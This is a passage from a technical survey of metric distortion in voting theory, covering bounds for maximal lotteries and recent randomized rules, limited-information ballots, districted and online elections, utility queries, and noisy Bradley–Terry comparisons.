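Here z has the fewest first places but is more likely to win than y, so an alternative's number of first places does not determine its probability of winning.

### Biased metrics

To bound the distortion of a lottery, one has to consider every metric that fits the ballots. Charikar and Ramakrishnan reduced these to a much smaller family, the *biased metrics*. Fix the best alternative X and the distance D(j) from X to each alternative j. Then put every voter as close to X as her ranking allows, and make her extra cost for every other alternative as large as possible:

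> d(v, X) = ½ × the largest D(j) − D(k) over all pairs where v ranks j above k (or 0 if none is positive)
>
> d(v, j) − d(v, X) = the smallest D(k) among j and the alternatives that v ranks below j

Both formulas follow from the triangle inequality. If v ranks j above k, then D(j) ≤ d(v, X) + d(v, j) ≤ d(v, X) + d(v, k) ≤ 2d(v, X) + D(k), so she cannot be any closer to X. Also, d(v, j) ≤ d(v, k) ≤ d(v, X) + D(k), so for a given d(v, X) she cannot be any farther from j. No other metric with the same values of D has a higher ratio. The worst case therefore depends on only m numbers, one for each alternative, rather than on the distance between every voter and every alternative. Both metrics in the 20-voter example are biased metrics.

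This gives a fairly short proof that maximal lotteries has distortion at most 3. Choose a distance t, and call an alternative *near* if it is within t of X and *far* otherwise. An alternative is more than t farther from a voter than X is exactly when she ranks every near alternative above it. Let E be the probability that this holds for a random voter and an alternative drawn from the lottery. Let N be the share of voters who rank some far alternative above X. Each of these voters must be more than t/2 from X.

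Adding E up over all values of t gives the lottery's average extra cost, while adding up N gives at most twice the average cost of X. If E ≤ λN for every t, the distortion is therefore at most 1 + 2λ. For maximal lotteries, λ = 1 is enough. Let f be the probability that the lottery picks a far alternative, and suppose it can pick near ones too:

1. The lottery's near alternatives cannot beat its far ones more than half the time on average. Otherwise a player could beat the equilibrium by naming only the near ones. So E is at most f/2.
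2. Let w be the probability that a random voter prefers a draw from the far alternatives to X. This is at most N. If a voter prefers a near alternative to X, then for any far alternative, she either prefers the near one to it or prefers it to X. The near draws therefore beat X with probability at most 1/2 + w.
3. The whole lottery beats X at least half the time, so 1/2 ≤ fw + (1 − f)(1/2 + w). This simplifies to f/2 ≤ w. Therefore E ≤ f/2 ≤ w ≤ N.

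The proof also shows when maximal lotteries does badly. Since E never exceeds 1/2, the bound is loose whenever N is well above 1/2. The ratio can be close to 3 only if nearly half of the voters are clustered tightly around X, as in the earlier election with 51 voters at the midpoint and 50 at b. There the lottery elects a with certainty, and the ratio is about 2.96.

### The 2.753 rule

The partner rule only needs to do well when such a cluster exists. Suppose clearly more than half of the voters prefer some alternative k to X. Then at least one of them is in the cluster. Since she is very close to X and prefers k, k must be close to X too. An alternative that a large majority prefers to X is therefore nearly as good as X.

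Charikar and colleagues designed two rules that use this information. Both have a threshold β between 1/2 and 1:

- *Random Consensus Builder* draws a voter and goes through her ranking from bottom to top. When it reaches an alternative, it eliminates everything she ranks higher that loses to that alternative by a share of at least β. The last alternative it reaches wins.
- *RaDiUS* first removes every alternative outside Munagala and Wang's weighted uncovered set (with λ = β), meaning those that fail both of the set's tests against some rival. It then draws a voter and elects her favourite among those left.

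In the election with the cycle, if β = 0.7, only y's win over z is large enough to count, since 75% of the voters prefer y to z. RaDiUS removes z, so the 25 voters who rank z first support x, which wins with probability 0.65. Random Consensus Builder gives the same result. If it draws a voter who ranks z, x, y, it starts with y, which eliminates z, and then elects x.

Neither rule beats 3 alone. RaDiUS has a distortion of 1 + 2/β, which is above 3 for every β below 1, and Random Consensus Builder has at least this distortion. The mixture works because of how their bounds depend on the metric. Let R be twice the voters' average distance to X. For each β, the metric determines a number α(β), such that any alternative preferred to X by a share of at least β lies within α(β) × R of X. The average extra cost is then at most:

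- (α(β) + β) × R for Random Consensus Builder,
- (α(β) × (1 − β²) + β) × R for RaDiUS,
- (1 − A) × R for maximal lotteries, where A is the area under α(β) between β = 1/2 and β = 1.

The partner rules do worse when α is large, but maximal lotteries do better. If α is close to 0, a partner rule with β slightly above 1/2 has an extra cost of about R/2, which gives a ratio of about 2.

The right mixture makes the α terms cancel, so the bound no longer depends on the metric. One such rule uses maximal lotteries with probability 0.707 and otherwise runs Random Consensus Builder with β drawn uniformly between 0.5 and 0.914. The average β is 0.707, so the extra cost is at most (0.707 + 0.293 × 0.707)R = 0.914R, and the distortion is at most 1 + 2 × 0.914, or about 2.83. RaDiUS multiplies α by 1 − β², so a mixture with RaDiUS can use maximal lotteries with a lower probability, about 0.55. With β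 between 0.5 and 0.876, this mixture has distortion at most 2.753.

### From 2.753 to 2.1248

In August 2026, Frank (2026), in *An improved bound for the randomized metric distortion problem*, and Qilin Ye independently lowered this bound to 2.5. Their partner rule, which Frank calls *Integrated Veto*, runs the simultaneous vetoes of Kizilkaya and Kempe, which gradually use up each alternative's first-place votes. It elects each alternative with probability proportional to its average score over the whole process, rather than electing the last survivor. In the earlier five-voter election, where simultaneous vetoes elected b alone, Integrated Veto elects a with probability 0.267, b with 0.348 and c with 0.385.

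For this rule, E is at most N². Far alternatives start with at most a fraction N of the points, because every voter whose favourite is far ranks it above X. While a far alternative still has points, every voter who ranks all the near alternatives above it lowers some far alternative's score. The more such voters there are, the faster the far alternatives lose their points. Maximal lotteries has an E of at most min(N, 1/2). An equal mixture of the two rules therefore has an E of at most N²/2 + min(N, 1/2)/2, which never exceeds 3N/4, so its distortion is at most 1 + 2 × 3/4 = 2.5. Frank gives elections in which the mixture's ratio approaches 2.5, so lowering the bound further required a different rule.

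The next improvements came from stable lotteries, which had already given the best order of distortion for unit-sum utilities. A *stable k-lottery* comes from the same kind of game, with k independent draws from a lottery in place of a committee. The rule elects a winner by drawing once from that lottery. With k = 1 the rule is maximal lotteries, and as k grows it approaches random dictatorship.

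As before, a random voter prefers the opponent's alternative to all k draws with probability at most 1/(k + 1). So with k = 2, at most a third of the voters can prefer X to everything the lottery might elect, whereas maximal lotteries allows up to half. This limits the size of the cluster of voters around X that causes high distortion. Cai and colleagues prove that the distortion is exactly 7/3 (about 2.33) for k = 2 and k = 3. For larger k it rises again towards 3.

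Shah reached a bound of 2.1441 by randomizing the number of draws among 1, 2, 9 and 10. The rule fixes a single lottery before this number is known, so it is not a mixture of four stable lotteries. Cai and colleagues used a wider family of games, which Charikar, Lassota and others had introduced in 2025 for committee elections. If a voter prefers the opponent's alternative to a share r of the lottery, that alternative beats k independent draws with probability rᵏ. The wider family replaces rᵏ with other increasing functions of r, and Cai and colleagues found one that gives a distortion of at most 2.1248.

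These 2026 results are preprints, and language models contributed much of the mathematics. Shah obtained the proofs with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and checked them. Cai and colleagues say that the main ideas in their analysis came from that model and its successor, GPT-6 Astra. Their proof of the 2.1248 bound also uses computer scripts to verify some inequalities.

The best possible distortion for a randomized rule therefore lies between 2.11264 and 2.1248. Cai and colleagues also prove that no choice of function in this family of games can guarantee a distortion below 2.1232. If the best possible distortion is 2.11264, as Charikar and Ramakrishnan conjectured, achieving it will require a rule outside this family.

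## What if a rule sees less, or more, than full rankings?

Better ways of counting full rankings can now reduce metric distortion very little. To see how missing information affects distortion, one has to change what voters report on the ballot.

### Ballots with only k positions

Few voters would rank 100 alternatives. New York City's ballots have five places and San Francisco's have ten, as Sun and Zhu (2026) note in *Deterministic Metric Distortion of Top-2 Voting*. Kempe (2019), in *Communication, Distortion, and Randomness in Metric Voting*, proved that if voters reveal only which alternatives hold k particular positions in their rankings of m alternatives, every deterministic rule has a distortion of at least 2m/k − 1.

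Suppose there are 100 alternatives, each of 100 voters lists her top ten, and every alternative appears on ten ballots. The ballots don't favour any alternative, and the rule elects w.

- The ten voters who list w are half a unit from every alternative.
- The other 90 voters stand at the same point as all the other alternatives, one unit from w. Their ballots don't mention w, so they may well rank it last.

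The voters' total distance is 10 × 1/2 + 90 × 1 = 95 to w and 10 × 1/2 = 5 to any other alternative, a ratio of 19. In general, only a share k/m of the voters provide any evidence for w. Doubling k doubles this share and roughly halves the ratio, so the ratio grows like m/k.

Kempe also extended Copeland to these ballots. In his version, x beats y if at least a fraction k/(3m) of the voters are known to prefer x to y, and the winner is connected to every rival by a chain of at most three such wins. His bound for chains of alternatives then gives a distortion of at most 12m/k. Anagnostides, Fotakis and Patsilinakos (2021), in *Metric-Distortion Bounds under Limited Information*, showed that some alternative always needs chains of at most two wins to reach every rival, which lowers the bound to 6m/k + 1. For ten places and 100 alternatives, the best possible distortion is therefore between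 19 and 61. They also conjecture that a partial version of the perfect matching behind plurality matching always exists, which would lower the upper bound in this example from 61 to 39.

The best possible distortion is known exactly for very short ballots. When voters name only their favourite, it is 2m − 1, which plurality achieves. Sun and Zhu prove that adding a second choice lowers it to m − 1 when there are at least six alternatives, so with 100 alternatives it falls from 199 to 99. For two-choice ballots with fewer alternatives, it is about 3.83 with four and about 4.12 with five.

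Other ballot formats face a similar limit. If each voter sends b bits (yes-or-no digits) in a single round, and everyone uses the same code, Kempe shows that a deterministic rule has distortion of at least (2m − 4)/b − 1 with m candidates. For distortion to be finite, the message must also identify the voter's favourite. If two possible favourites shared a message, every voter could send it while located exactly at the one the rule does not elect, which would make the ratio infinite. With 100 candidates, identifying the favourite takes seven bits, for which the bound is 27.

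Kempe left open whether some way of encoding votes could achieve constant distortion with a fixed number of bits per alternative. According to *Improved Metric Distortion Bounds for Deterministic Weighted-Tournament Voting Rules* (2026), Frank and Peters showed that this is possible if voters know each alternative's share of first choices before they vote. Their protocol uses approval ballots and has distortion 2 + √5, or about 4.24.

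Lotteries need much less information. With m alternatives, a lottery that uses only voters' first choices can guarantee a distortion of 3 − 2/m, which is 2.98 when m is 100. Longer ballots help only slightly at first. According to Kempe, earlier work by Gross and others implies that no lottery based on top-ten ballots can guarantee less than 2.8 with 100 alternatives.

A lottery based only on pairwise counts can't guarantee distortion below 3. If it can also use the number of voters who rank each set of three alternatives in each order, the best possible guarantee is 7/3.

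### A few comparisons per voter

A group can also decide by a series of majority votes between two alternatives. Anagnostides and colleagues analyse a knockout tournament, which needs only 99 votes for 100 alternatives, whereas Copeland needs all 4,950 pairs. The tournament has seven rounds, so a chain of at most seven majority wins leads from the winner to any rival. By Kempe's chain bound, the distortion is at most 15, and in general it grows like log m. With fewer than m − 1 votes, the distortion is unbounded, because the alternatives then fall into at least two groups with no votes between them, and all the voters may be located at an alternative in a group that doesn't contain the winner.

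Everyone takes part in each of these votes, which is impractical when people can answer only a few questions. Ebadian, Halpern and Micha (2024), in *Metric Distortion with Elicited Pairwise Comparisons*, give the examples of training language models on human comparisons and of Polis, a platform where people vote on each other's comments. They allow each voter at most t comparisons, and different voters may compare different pairs.

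The lower bound works much as it does for short ballots. Each voter's t comparisons cover at most 2t of the m alternatives, so some alternative appears in the comparisons of at most a share 2t/m of the voters. The other voters may love it or hate it, so the distortion is at least m/t − 1. With five comparisons per voter and 100 alternatives, the bound is again 19, because in both cases only a tenth of the voters provide any information about the alternative.

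Ebadian and colleagues' method comes within a constant factor of this limit. It presents t + 1 alternatives at a time to a new group of voters. The first half of the group name their favourites, and the others take turns to veto, as in Plurality Veto. The surviving alternative then faces the next t alternatives. Each voter makes at most t comparisons and takes part in only one round. The distortion is at most 8⌈(m − 1)/t⌉ + 1, where the brackets mean rounding up. In the example this bound is 161, which is far above the limit because of the constants.

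This method chooses each question in light of earlier answers. The distortion can be much higher without that freedom:

| A question may depend on | Order of the best distortion |
|---|---|
| All earlier answers | m/t |
| Other voters' answers only | between m/t and m/t + log m |
| The same voter's answers only | m²/t², up to a factor of log² t |
| Nothing, because all questions are fixed in advance | m²/t |

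When the questions are fixed in advance, they have to cover about m²/2 pairs, so some pair gets very few answers. If the two alternatives in that pair beat all the others, the choice between them depends on the few voters who were asked to compare them. For five questions and 100 alternatives, m/t is 20 and m²/t is 2,000.

Ebadian and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds become impractical when any statement in a natural language can be an alternative. Without further assumptions about how the alternatives are related, no rule can have bounded distortion if some alternatives never appear in a question. Their model also assumes error-free answers, unlike models in which each person makes a single noisy comparison.

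Asking fewer people increases distortion much less than asking each person fewer questions. Anagnostides and colleagues show that full rankings from a random sample of voters are enough for a distortion of 3 + ε with 99% probability. The required sample size is proportional to m/ε², regardless of the population's size.

### Elections decided through districts

An election can also lose information between two stages of counting. *The Distortion of Distributed Metric Social Choice* (Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and Voudouris, 2021) studies elections in which each district picks one alternative as its representative, and the final choice depends only on these representatives.

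Suppose the districts are equal in size and a narrowly beats b in just over half of them, while everyone in the other districts prefers b. Then a wins with the support of just over a quarter of the voters. If those supporters stand midway between a and b and everyone else stands at b, the voters' total distance to a is almost seven times their total distance to b. Anshelevich and colleagues report that no deterministic rule based on rankings can guarantee a ratio below 7, and they give a rule that guarantees at most 11. If everyone's position lies on a line, a rule can guarantee 7.

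The bound of 11 comes from a general formula. A rule with distortion α within districts and one with distortion β between them have a combined distortion of at most α + β + αβ. Plurality matching has distortion 3 within districts. It has distortion 2 between them, because each representative counts as a voter located exactly at her favourite candidate. The formula then gives 3 + 2 + 6 = 11.

If both rules know every distance, they can choose perfectly, so α and β are 1, but the formula still gives 3. For example, suppose everyone in one district stands almost midway between a and b but slightly closer to a, and everyone in another stands at b. The representatives are a and b, which hides how slightly the first district's voters prefer a. Electing a leads to a total distance about three times that of b.

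### Alternatives that arrive one at a time

Online voting, where a rule cannot return to an alternative it has rejected, increases metric distortion only slightly. Ghasemi and colleagues show that always keeping a winner from Munagala and Wang's weighted uncovered set achieves a distortion of 2 + √5. They also prove a lower bound of √13, which is exact for three alternatives.

With unit-sum utilities, the best distortion a deterministic rule can achieve grows with the number of voters, unless all the alternatives are present from the start. Suppose eight voters split evenly between the first two alternatives, and the rule keeps one of them, a.

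1. The third alternative becomes the favourite of two of a's four supporters, and everyone else ranks it last. Whether or not the rule switches, its choice now has only two first places.
2. The fourth alternative splits those two voters in the same way, which leaves the rule's choice with one.
3. The fifth becomes the favourite of that one voter, and everyone else ranks it last. The rule has to take it, because its current choice no longer has any first places and may be worth nothing to anyone.

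The final winner may have welfare of only 1/5, while the second alternative, which the rule has already rejected, is still the favourite of four voters. The distortion is at least 25, compared with 13.5 for plurality when all five alternatives are available. In general, the distortion is about (2/3)mn, and Ghasemi and colleagues give a rule whose distortion is close to this.

Lotteries can avoid the penalty. Under the harmonic rule, adding a new alternative never raises an existing one's chance of winning. For example, if a newcomer lowers the current winner's chance from 0.5 to 0.4, the online version keeps that winner with probability 0.4/0.5 and otherwise switches to the newcomer. Each alternative always has the same chance as in an ordinary election, so the distortion is still of order √(m log m).

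### Asking for a few numbers

*Peeking Behind the Ordinal Curtain* (Amanatidis, Birmpas and colleagues, 2019) studies rules that have full rankings and can also query each voter for a few of her utilities. It drops the unit-sum assumption and allows any non-negative utilities, so rankings alone would give infinite distortion.

Suppose each voter states her utilities for her top q alternatives, and the alternative with the largest stated total, R, wins. The stated part of the best alternative's welfare is at most R. A voter who didn't state her utility for it ranks it below her top q, so she values it at no more than the average of the q numbers she gave. These averages add up to at most (m − 1)R/q, so the distortion is at most 1 + (m − 1)/q. With 100 alternatives, this bound is 100 if each voter states one number and 10.9 if each states ten, while plurality has a distortion of 5,001 even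 with the unit-sum assumption.

For long lists, spreading the questions across the ranking gives a better guarantee than asking only about the top alternatives. The rule asks for the voter's utility for her favourite, then repeatedly halves the list to find the last alternative she values at least 1/√m times as much. It treats every alternative after her favourite, down to and including that one, as having exactly 1/√m of her favourite's utility, and the rest as having none. Each of these two simplifications can contribute up to √m to the distortion, so the total is at most 2√m. For 1,000 alternatives, this method takes about 11 questions and guarantees a distortion of at most about 63, compared with 92 when asking for the top 11 utilities. For 100 alternatives and eight questions, asking for the top utilities is better, with a guarantee of about 13 compared with 20 for the halving method.

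More thresholds give a finer approximation. With ten thresholds and 1,000 alternatives, about 100 questions per voter are enough for a distortion below 4. With m alternatives, on the order of log² m questions per voter are enough to keep distortion below a constant, but no fixed number of questions is enough for every m. With one question per voter, the best possible distortion is of order m.

If voters' answers are within a constant factor of the truth, the bounds worsen by only a constant factor. Under the unit-sum assumption, voters don't have to give numbers at all. Asking on the order of log² m questions such as "Is a worth at least twice as much to you as b?" again gives constant distortion.

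### Asking how strong a preference is

Questions about ratios help with metric costs too. In 2019, Abramowitz, Anshelevich and Zhu studied rules that use the number of voters who are at least τ times as close to one alternative as to another. With two alternatives, this takes one extra yes-or-no question per voter. Her preference counts as strong if she answers yes and mild otherwise.

The choice of τ involves a trade-off. *Metric Distortion with Preference Intensities* (2026) shows that with two alternatives on a line, distortion is at least the larger of (3 − α)/(1 + α) and 1 + 2α, where α = 1/τ. The first bound comes from an even split between voters with mild preferences, and the second from an even split between voters with strong ones. Raising τ increases the first bound and lowers the second, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal. This happens at τ = 1 + √2 (about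 2.41), where both are 2√2 − 1 (about 1.83). *Improved Metric Distortion via Threshold Approvals* (2023) derives the same limit from the 2019 work and shows that it is achievable on a line.

In fact, a simple weighted vote between two alternatives achieves it in any metric space. Count each strong preference as one vote and each mild preference as √2 − 1, or about 0.41 votes. To check the guarantee, put a and b one unit apart and work out the most each voter can add to the cost of a minus 1.83 times the cost of b:

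- A strong supporter of b adds at most 1, and a mild one at most 0.41.
- A mild supporter of a adds at most −0.41, and a strong one at most −1.

If a wins the weighted vote, these amounts sum to zero or less, so a's total distance from the voters is at most 1.83 times b's. For example, if 60 voters mildly prefer a and 40 strongly prefer b, the weighted totals are about 25 and 40, so b wins despite having fewer supporters.

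If voters reported their exact ratios, the same method would give a distortion of √2, or about 1.41, which is the best possible for a deterministic rule. Some loss remains because a ratio doesn't show how far a voter is from either alternative.

The table gives the best known guarantees, with lower limits where they differ.

| Information seen | Model | Best known ratio |
|---|---|---|
| First choices | Metric, deterministic | 2m − 1 |
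| Top two choices, m ≥ 6 | Metric, deterministic | m − 1 |
| Top k choices | Metric, deterministic | 6m/k + 1 (limit: 2m/k − 1, or 3 if larger) |
| First choices | Metric, randomized | 3 − 2/m |
| m − 1 majority votes | Metric, deterministic | order log m |
| t comparisons per voter, t < m | Metric, deterministic | 8⌈(m − 1)/t⌉ + 1 (limit: m/t − 1) |
| Rankings, counted by district | Metric, deterministic | 11 (limit: 7) |
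| Rankings, alternatives arriving in turn | Metric, deterministic | 4.24 (limit: 3.61) |
| Full rankings | Metric, deterministic | 3 |
| Full rankings | Metric, randomized | 2.1248 (limit: 2.1126) |
| Preferences marked strong or mild, m = 2 | Metric, deterministic | 1.83 |
| Rankings, alternatives arriving in turn | Unit-sum, deterministic | about (2/3)mn |
| Full rankings | Unit-sum, deterministic | 1 + m²/2 (limit: about half that) |
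| Full rankings | Unit-sum, randomized | 2√m (limit: √m/2) |
| Rankings and top q utilities | Any utilities, deterministic | 1 + (m − 1)/q |
| Rankings and order log² m utilities | Any utilities, deterministic | constant |

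## What changes when people's choices are noisy?

Asking voters how strongly they prefer one alternative to another lowers distortion, but it also makes voting harder. Inconsistent answers can supply similar information without an extra question. If someone chooses between the same two meals many times and picks the first 99% of the time, she probably likes it much more. If she picks it 55% of the time, she is close to indifferent. The results so far assume that everyone reports their ranking without error, which removes this information.

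### Voting in proportion to utility

The simplest version of this idea comes from Caragiannis and Procaccia (2011), in *Voting almost maximizes social welfare despite limited communication*. They study cooperative systems of software agents, whose designer can decide how each agent turns its utilities into a vote. Suppose each agent's utilities add up to 1, and it votes for a single alternative with probability equal to its utility for that alternative. The expected number of votes for an alternative x is then the sum of all agents' utilities for x, which is its social welfare, so the vote count is an unbiased estimate of welfare.

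In the earlier even split, half the voters were indifferent between a and b and the other half valued only b. If 1,000 such voters each vote at random, with probabilities proportional to their utilities, the 500 indifferent ones give each alternative about 250 votes, and the other 500 all vote for b. The totals are about 250 for a and 750 for b, roughly proportional to the true welfares. Chance typically shifts these totals by only about 11 votes, so b is almost certain to win. Caragiannis and Procaccia find that randomized votes can achieve very low distortion, especially when there are many more voters than alternatives.

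The method works because the probability of a vote is a linear function of utility, so averaging the votes also averages the utilities. Human choices probably don't follow a linear rule, and the standard model of them is nonlinear.

### The Bradley–Terry model

In the *Bradley–Terry model*, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952, a person with utilities u compares x and y as follows:

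> probability of choosing x over y = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β × (u(x) − u(y))))

The parameter β controls how reliably choices follow utilities. At β = 0 every choice is a coin toss, and as β grows the person picks her preferred alternative more and more consistently. Gölz and colleagues suggest imagining someone who picks the worst possible alternative over the best possible one 1% of the time. If utilities run from 0 to 1, this means β = ln 99, or about 4.6, and the model gives these probabilities:

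| Utility of x minus utility of y | Chance of choosing x |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.01 | 51.1% |
| 0.1 | 61.3% |
| 0.5 | 90.9% |
| 1 | 99% |

Gölz and colleagues apply this model to a large population of users with different utilities. They require only that each utility lies between 0 and 1, a weaker condition than unit-sum, unit-range or approval utilities. Each comparison comes from a newly drawn user, who may answer only one question. The data therefore show the *win rate* of x over y, the share of comparisons between them that x wins, but not which users are alike. Gölz and colleagues calculate distortion from average utilities as the number of comparisons goes to infinity.

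If everyone had the same utilities, the win rates would determine them up to a constant, and the rule could pick the best alternative. When users' utilities differ, the win rates may not identify the best alternative. Suppose a quarter of users value y at 1 and x at 0, while the rest value x at 0.3 and y at 0. With β = 4.6, x wins about 60% of comparisons, although its average utility is 0.225 and y's is 0.25. If every user instead valued x 0.09 more than y, x would win just as often but would be the better choice. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that this ambiguity arises whenever the choice probability is not linear in the difference in utility.

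The model also gives everyone the same β, so someone who answers carelessly looks the same as someone with weak preferences. Noise is therefore informative only to the extent that people make errors for the same reason.

### Bounding win rates by average utility

A curve that is not too far from a straight line still says something about averages. Write U(x) for the average utility of x across all users. The argument uses two slopes:

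- T = β/4 is the slope of the choice curve at indifference, where it is steepest.
- C = p − 1/2 is the slope of the straight line from indifference to the largest possible difference in utility, where p is the chance of choosing an alternative worth 1 over one worth 0.

At β = 4.6, T is about 1.15 and C is 0.49. Gölz and colleagues prove that

> C × U(x) − T × U(y) ≤ (win rate of x over y) − 1/2 ≤ T × U(x) − C × U(y)

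The upper bound takes four steps:

1. For a user who likes x more than y, the curve lies below its tangent at indifference. Her chance of choosing x exceeds 1/2 by at most T × (u(x) − u(y)). Since C is no larger than T and utilities are not negative, this is at most T × u(x) − C × u(y).
2. For a user who likes y more, the curve is the mirror image. Her chance of choosing x falls short of 1/2 by at least C × (u(y) − u(x)).
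3. The excess over 1/2 is then at most C × u(x) − C × u(y), which is again no more than T × u(x) − C × u(y).
4. The same bound holds for every user, and it is linear in her utilities. Averaging over all users replaces u with U.

Swapping x and y gives the lower bound. The ratio of the two slopes measures how much the curve departs from a straight line:

> K = T ÷ C = (β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) ÷ (1 − e^(−β))

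For β = ln 99, K is 2.34. When β is close to 0, K is close to 1, because the curve is almost straight over the whole range of utilities. When β is large, K is close to β/2.

### Maximal lotteries

The bound on win rates directly implies a guarantee for maximal lotteries. This rule returns an equilibrium of the game in which two players each name an alternative. Let π be the lottery it returns and X the best alternative.

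1. An equilibrium lottery does at least as well as any opponent, including one who always names X. A draw from π therefore beats X in at least half of all comparisons on average.
2. By the upper bound on win rates, T × U(π) − C × U(X) is then at least 0.
3. Rearranging, U(X) is at most T/C = K times U(π).

The distortion of maximal lotteries is therefore at most K, for any number of alternatives. With 100 alternatives and exact rankings, no lottery can guarantee a ratio below about 5.7, even when each voter's utilities add up to 1. With noisy comparisons at β = 4.6, the maximal lotteries rule guarantees a ratio of at most 2.34 without that assumption. Some pairs can be compared more often than others, as long as every pair is compared enough times to estimate its win rate.

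When there are few alternatives and people choose reliably, a lottery that ignores their comparisons can have a better guarantee. If users pick the worst alternative over the best only 0.1% of the time, K is 3.46, which is worse than the guarantee of 3 from picking one of three alternatives at random.

Real data sets are finite, so Gölz and colleagues also bound the sampling error. The resulting loss in average utility shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n for n users, and it is larger when some alternatives rarely appear in comparisons.

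### Why Borda pays the factor twice

In the earlier example with 2,001 voters and exact rankings, Borda elected b because nearly everyone ranked it second, although each of these voters valued only a or only d. Under the Bradley–Terry model, voters who value b and c equally choose each half the time, so b no longer gains from being ranked second. At β = 4.6, b wins about 34% of its comparisons against the other three, while a and d each win about 66%.

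Noise makes Borda's distortion finite, but the proof has to use the bound on win rates twice. Each comparison now draws both alternatives independently from a fixed distribution, in which some may be more likely than others. An alternative's Borda score is its average win rate against a random draw from this distribution. Let M be the average utility of a draw, W the Borda winner and X the best alternative.

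1. The average Borda score is 1/2, so W's score is at least 1/2. By the upper bound on win rates, T × U(W) − C × M is at least 0, which means that M is at most K × U(W).
2. W's score is at least X's. Applying the upper bound to W and the lower bound to X gives T × U(W) − C × M ≥ C × U(X) − T × M.
3. Collecting terms, C × U(X) is at most T × U(W) + (T − C) × M.
4. Replacing M with its limit from step 1 leaves C × U(X) ≤ T × K × U(W). Since T/C is K, U(X) is at most K² times U(W).

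Maximal lotteries needs only one application because its equilibrium condition compares the lottery with X directly. Borda compares W and X through their results against other alternatives, and each of these two comparisons can fail to reflect some utility.

Gölz and colleagues also construct an example in which Borda does worse than K. It has three alternatives, and almost every comparison involves b. For β = 4.6, one version of the population is:

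| Share of users | Utility of a | Utility of b | Utility of c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.29% | 0.57 | 1 | 0 |
| 1.77% | 1 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 95.94% | 0 | 0 | just over 0.01 |

Here a ties with b, and c beats b by a tiny margin. Since almost all comparisons are against b, that margin gives c the highest Borda score. But a's average utility is 0.031, about 3.15 times c's 0.0098. a also beats c in direct comparisons, by 50.75% to 49.25%, but these are too rare to affect the scores much.

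As β grows, such examples give a ratio of about β, twice the guarantee of maximal lotteries. The table shows the formulas' values at three error rates.

| Chance of choosing the worst over the best | β | Maximal lotteries, at most | Borda, at least | Borda, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.20 | 1.37 | 1.55 | 1.89 |
| 1% | 4.60 | 2.34 | 3.15 | 5.50 |
| 0.1% | 6.91 | 3.46 | 5.15 | 11.97 |

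More reliable choices lead to worse guarantees here, because once someone almost always picks the alternative she prefers, her choices no longer show how strongly she prefers it.

### An election in which every pair ties

No rule can guarantee a ratio below K for large numbers of alternatives if each user makes only one comparison. To prove this, Gölz and colleagues use a population in which every comparison is a tie. At β = 4.6, it can look like this:

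- 2.29% of users value a at 1 and every other alternative at 0.
- The other 97.71% value a at 0 and every other alternative at 0.01.

A user in the small group chooses a over a rival 99% of the time, 49 percentage points above an even split. A user in the large group chooses a about 48.85% of the time, or 1.15 points below. The large group has about 43 times as many users, so the two effects cancel and a wins exactly half of its comparisons. The other alternatives are equally good for everyone, so they also tie with one another.

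The average utility of a is 0.0229, while that of every other alternative is 0.9771 × 0.01 = 0.00977, a ratio of 2.34. The votes are all coin tosses, so no rule can use them to identify a. Any lottery over m alternatives gives at least one of them a probability of at most 1/m, and that one could be a. For 100 alternatives, the lottery's distortion is therefore at least about 2.31. Adding alternatives and reducing the 0.01 towards 0 (with the group sizes adjusted to keep the ties) brings the ratio arbitrarily close to K. Maximal lotteries therefore has the lowest possible distortion.

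The users in the small group have preferences 100 times as strong as the others', but they shift the win rate only 43 times as much. Their preferences therefore count for less than they should by a factor of 2.34 (about 100/43).

In this election, even the best alternative gives the average user little utility, and choosing another lowers that utility by only 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1. The same construction can produce larger losses with a slightly smaller ratio. If the large group values the other alternatives at 0.3 instead of 0.01, the small group must make up about 38% of users to keep the ties. Average utility is then 0.379 for a and 0.186 for the rest, so a wrong choice lowers average utility by 0.19 and the ratio is 2.03.

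### When users answer more than once

With two or more comparisons per user, a rule can look for patterns in each user's answers. In the tied election, suppose each user compares one alternative with two different rivals, and the errors are independent. Alternative a wins both comparisons for about 25.6% of users, because its few strong supporters choose it nearly every time. Any other alternative wins both for exactly 25% of users when neither rival is a. With enough users, a rule could detect this difference and elect a.

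The usual rules don't use this evidence. Borda and maximal lotteries depend only on the total number of wins for each pair, not on whether the same person gave two answers. Gölz and colleagues extend their lower bound to every rule that gives a Condorcet loser a probability of at most 1/m. They raise the large group's utility for the other alternatives very slightly, so that a loses every comparison by a tiny margin. Any such rule must then choose a with probability at most 1/m, even though a is still the best alternative by a factor of almost K.

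The condition normally seems desirable, since few people would want to elect an alternative that loses to every rival. In this example, though, it prevents a rule from using evidence that a few people care a great deal. The bound also holds for rules that must elect a Condorcet winner with probability at least 1 − 1/m.

Halpern and colleagues report that under stronger assumptions, two comparisons per person are enough to identify the full mix of preferences in the population. They assume that each person's utility is a linear function of an alternative's known features, and that the mix meets some structural conditions. A rule could then maximise average utility or any other measure of welfare. Asking people to choose the best of three alternatives gives similar results in a related model, and the time someone takes to answer may also show how strongly she feels.

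### Noisy votes in a metric space

Noise can also change how voting rules rank by metric distortion. In the metric model without noise, random dictatorship has a distortion of 3 and Copeland has 5, although most people would consider Copeland the better rule. *Metric Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (Goyal and Sarmasarkar, 2024) shows that random errors can reverse this ranking.

Their voters respond to the ratio of two distances, whereas the Bradley–Terry model above uses a difference in utilities. A voter ranks x above y with probability

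> d(y)^θ ÷ (d(x)^θ + d(y)^θ)

where d is her distance to each alternative and θ plays the role of β. With θ = 2, she ranks an alternative above another that is twice as far away 80% of the time. Using ratios means that measuring distances in miles or kilometres makes no difference to how people vote. If the probability depended on the difference in distance, changing the unit would change the votes.

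With exact rankings, the ratio of 3 between two alternatives came from voters midway between X and W who all voted for W. Under the noisy model, a voter at the midpoint supports W only half the time. To win a majority, W needs voters who are clearly closer to it. In the worst case for θ = 2, about 59% of voters are 0.71 of the way from X to W, and each votes for W with probability 0.85. The rest are at X. Voters' average distance is then 0.41 to X and 0.59 to W, so the ratio falls from 3 to √2, or about 1.41.

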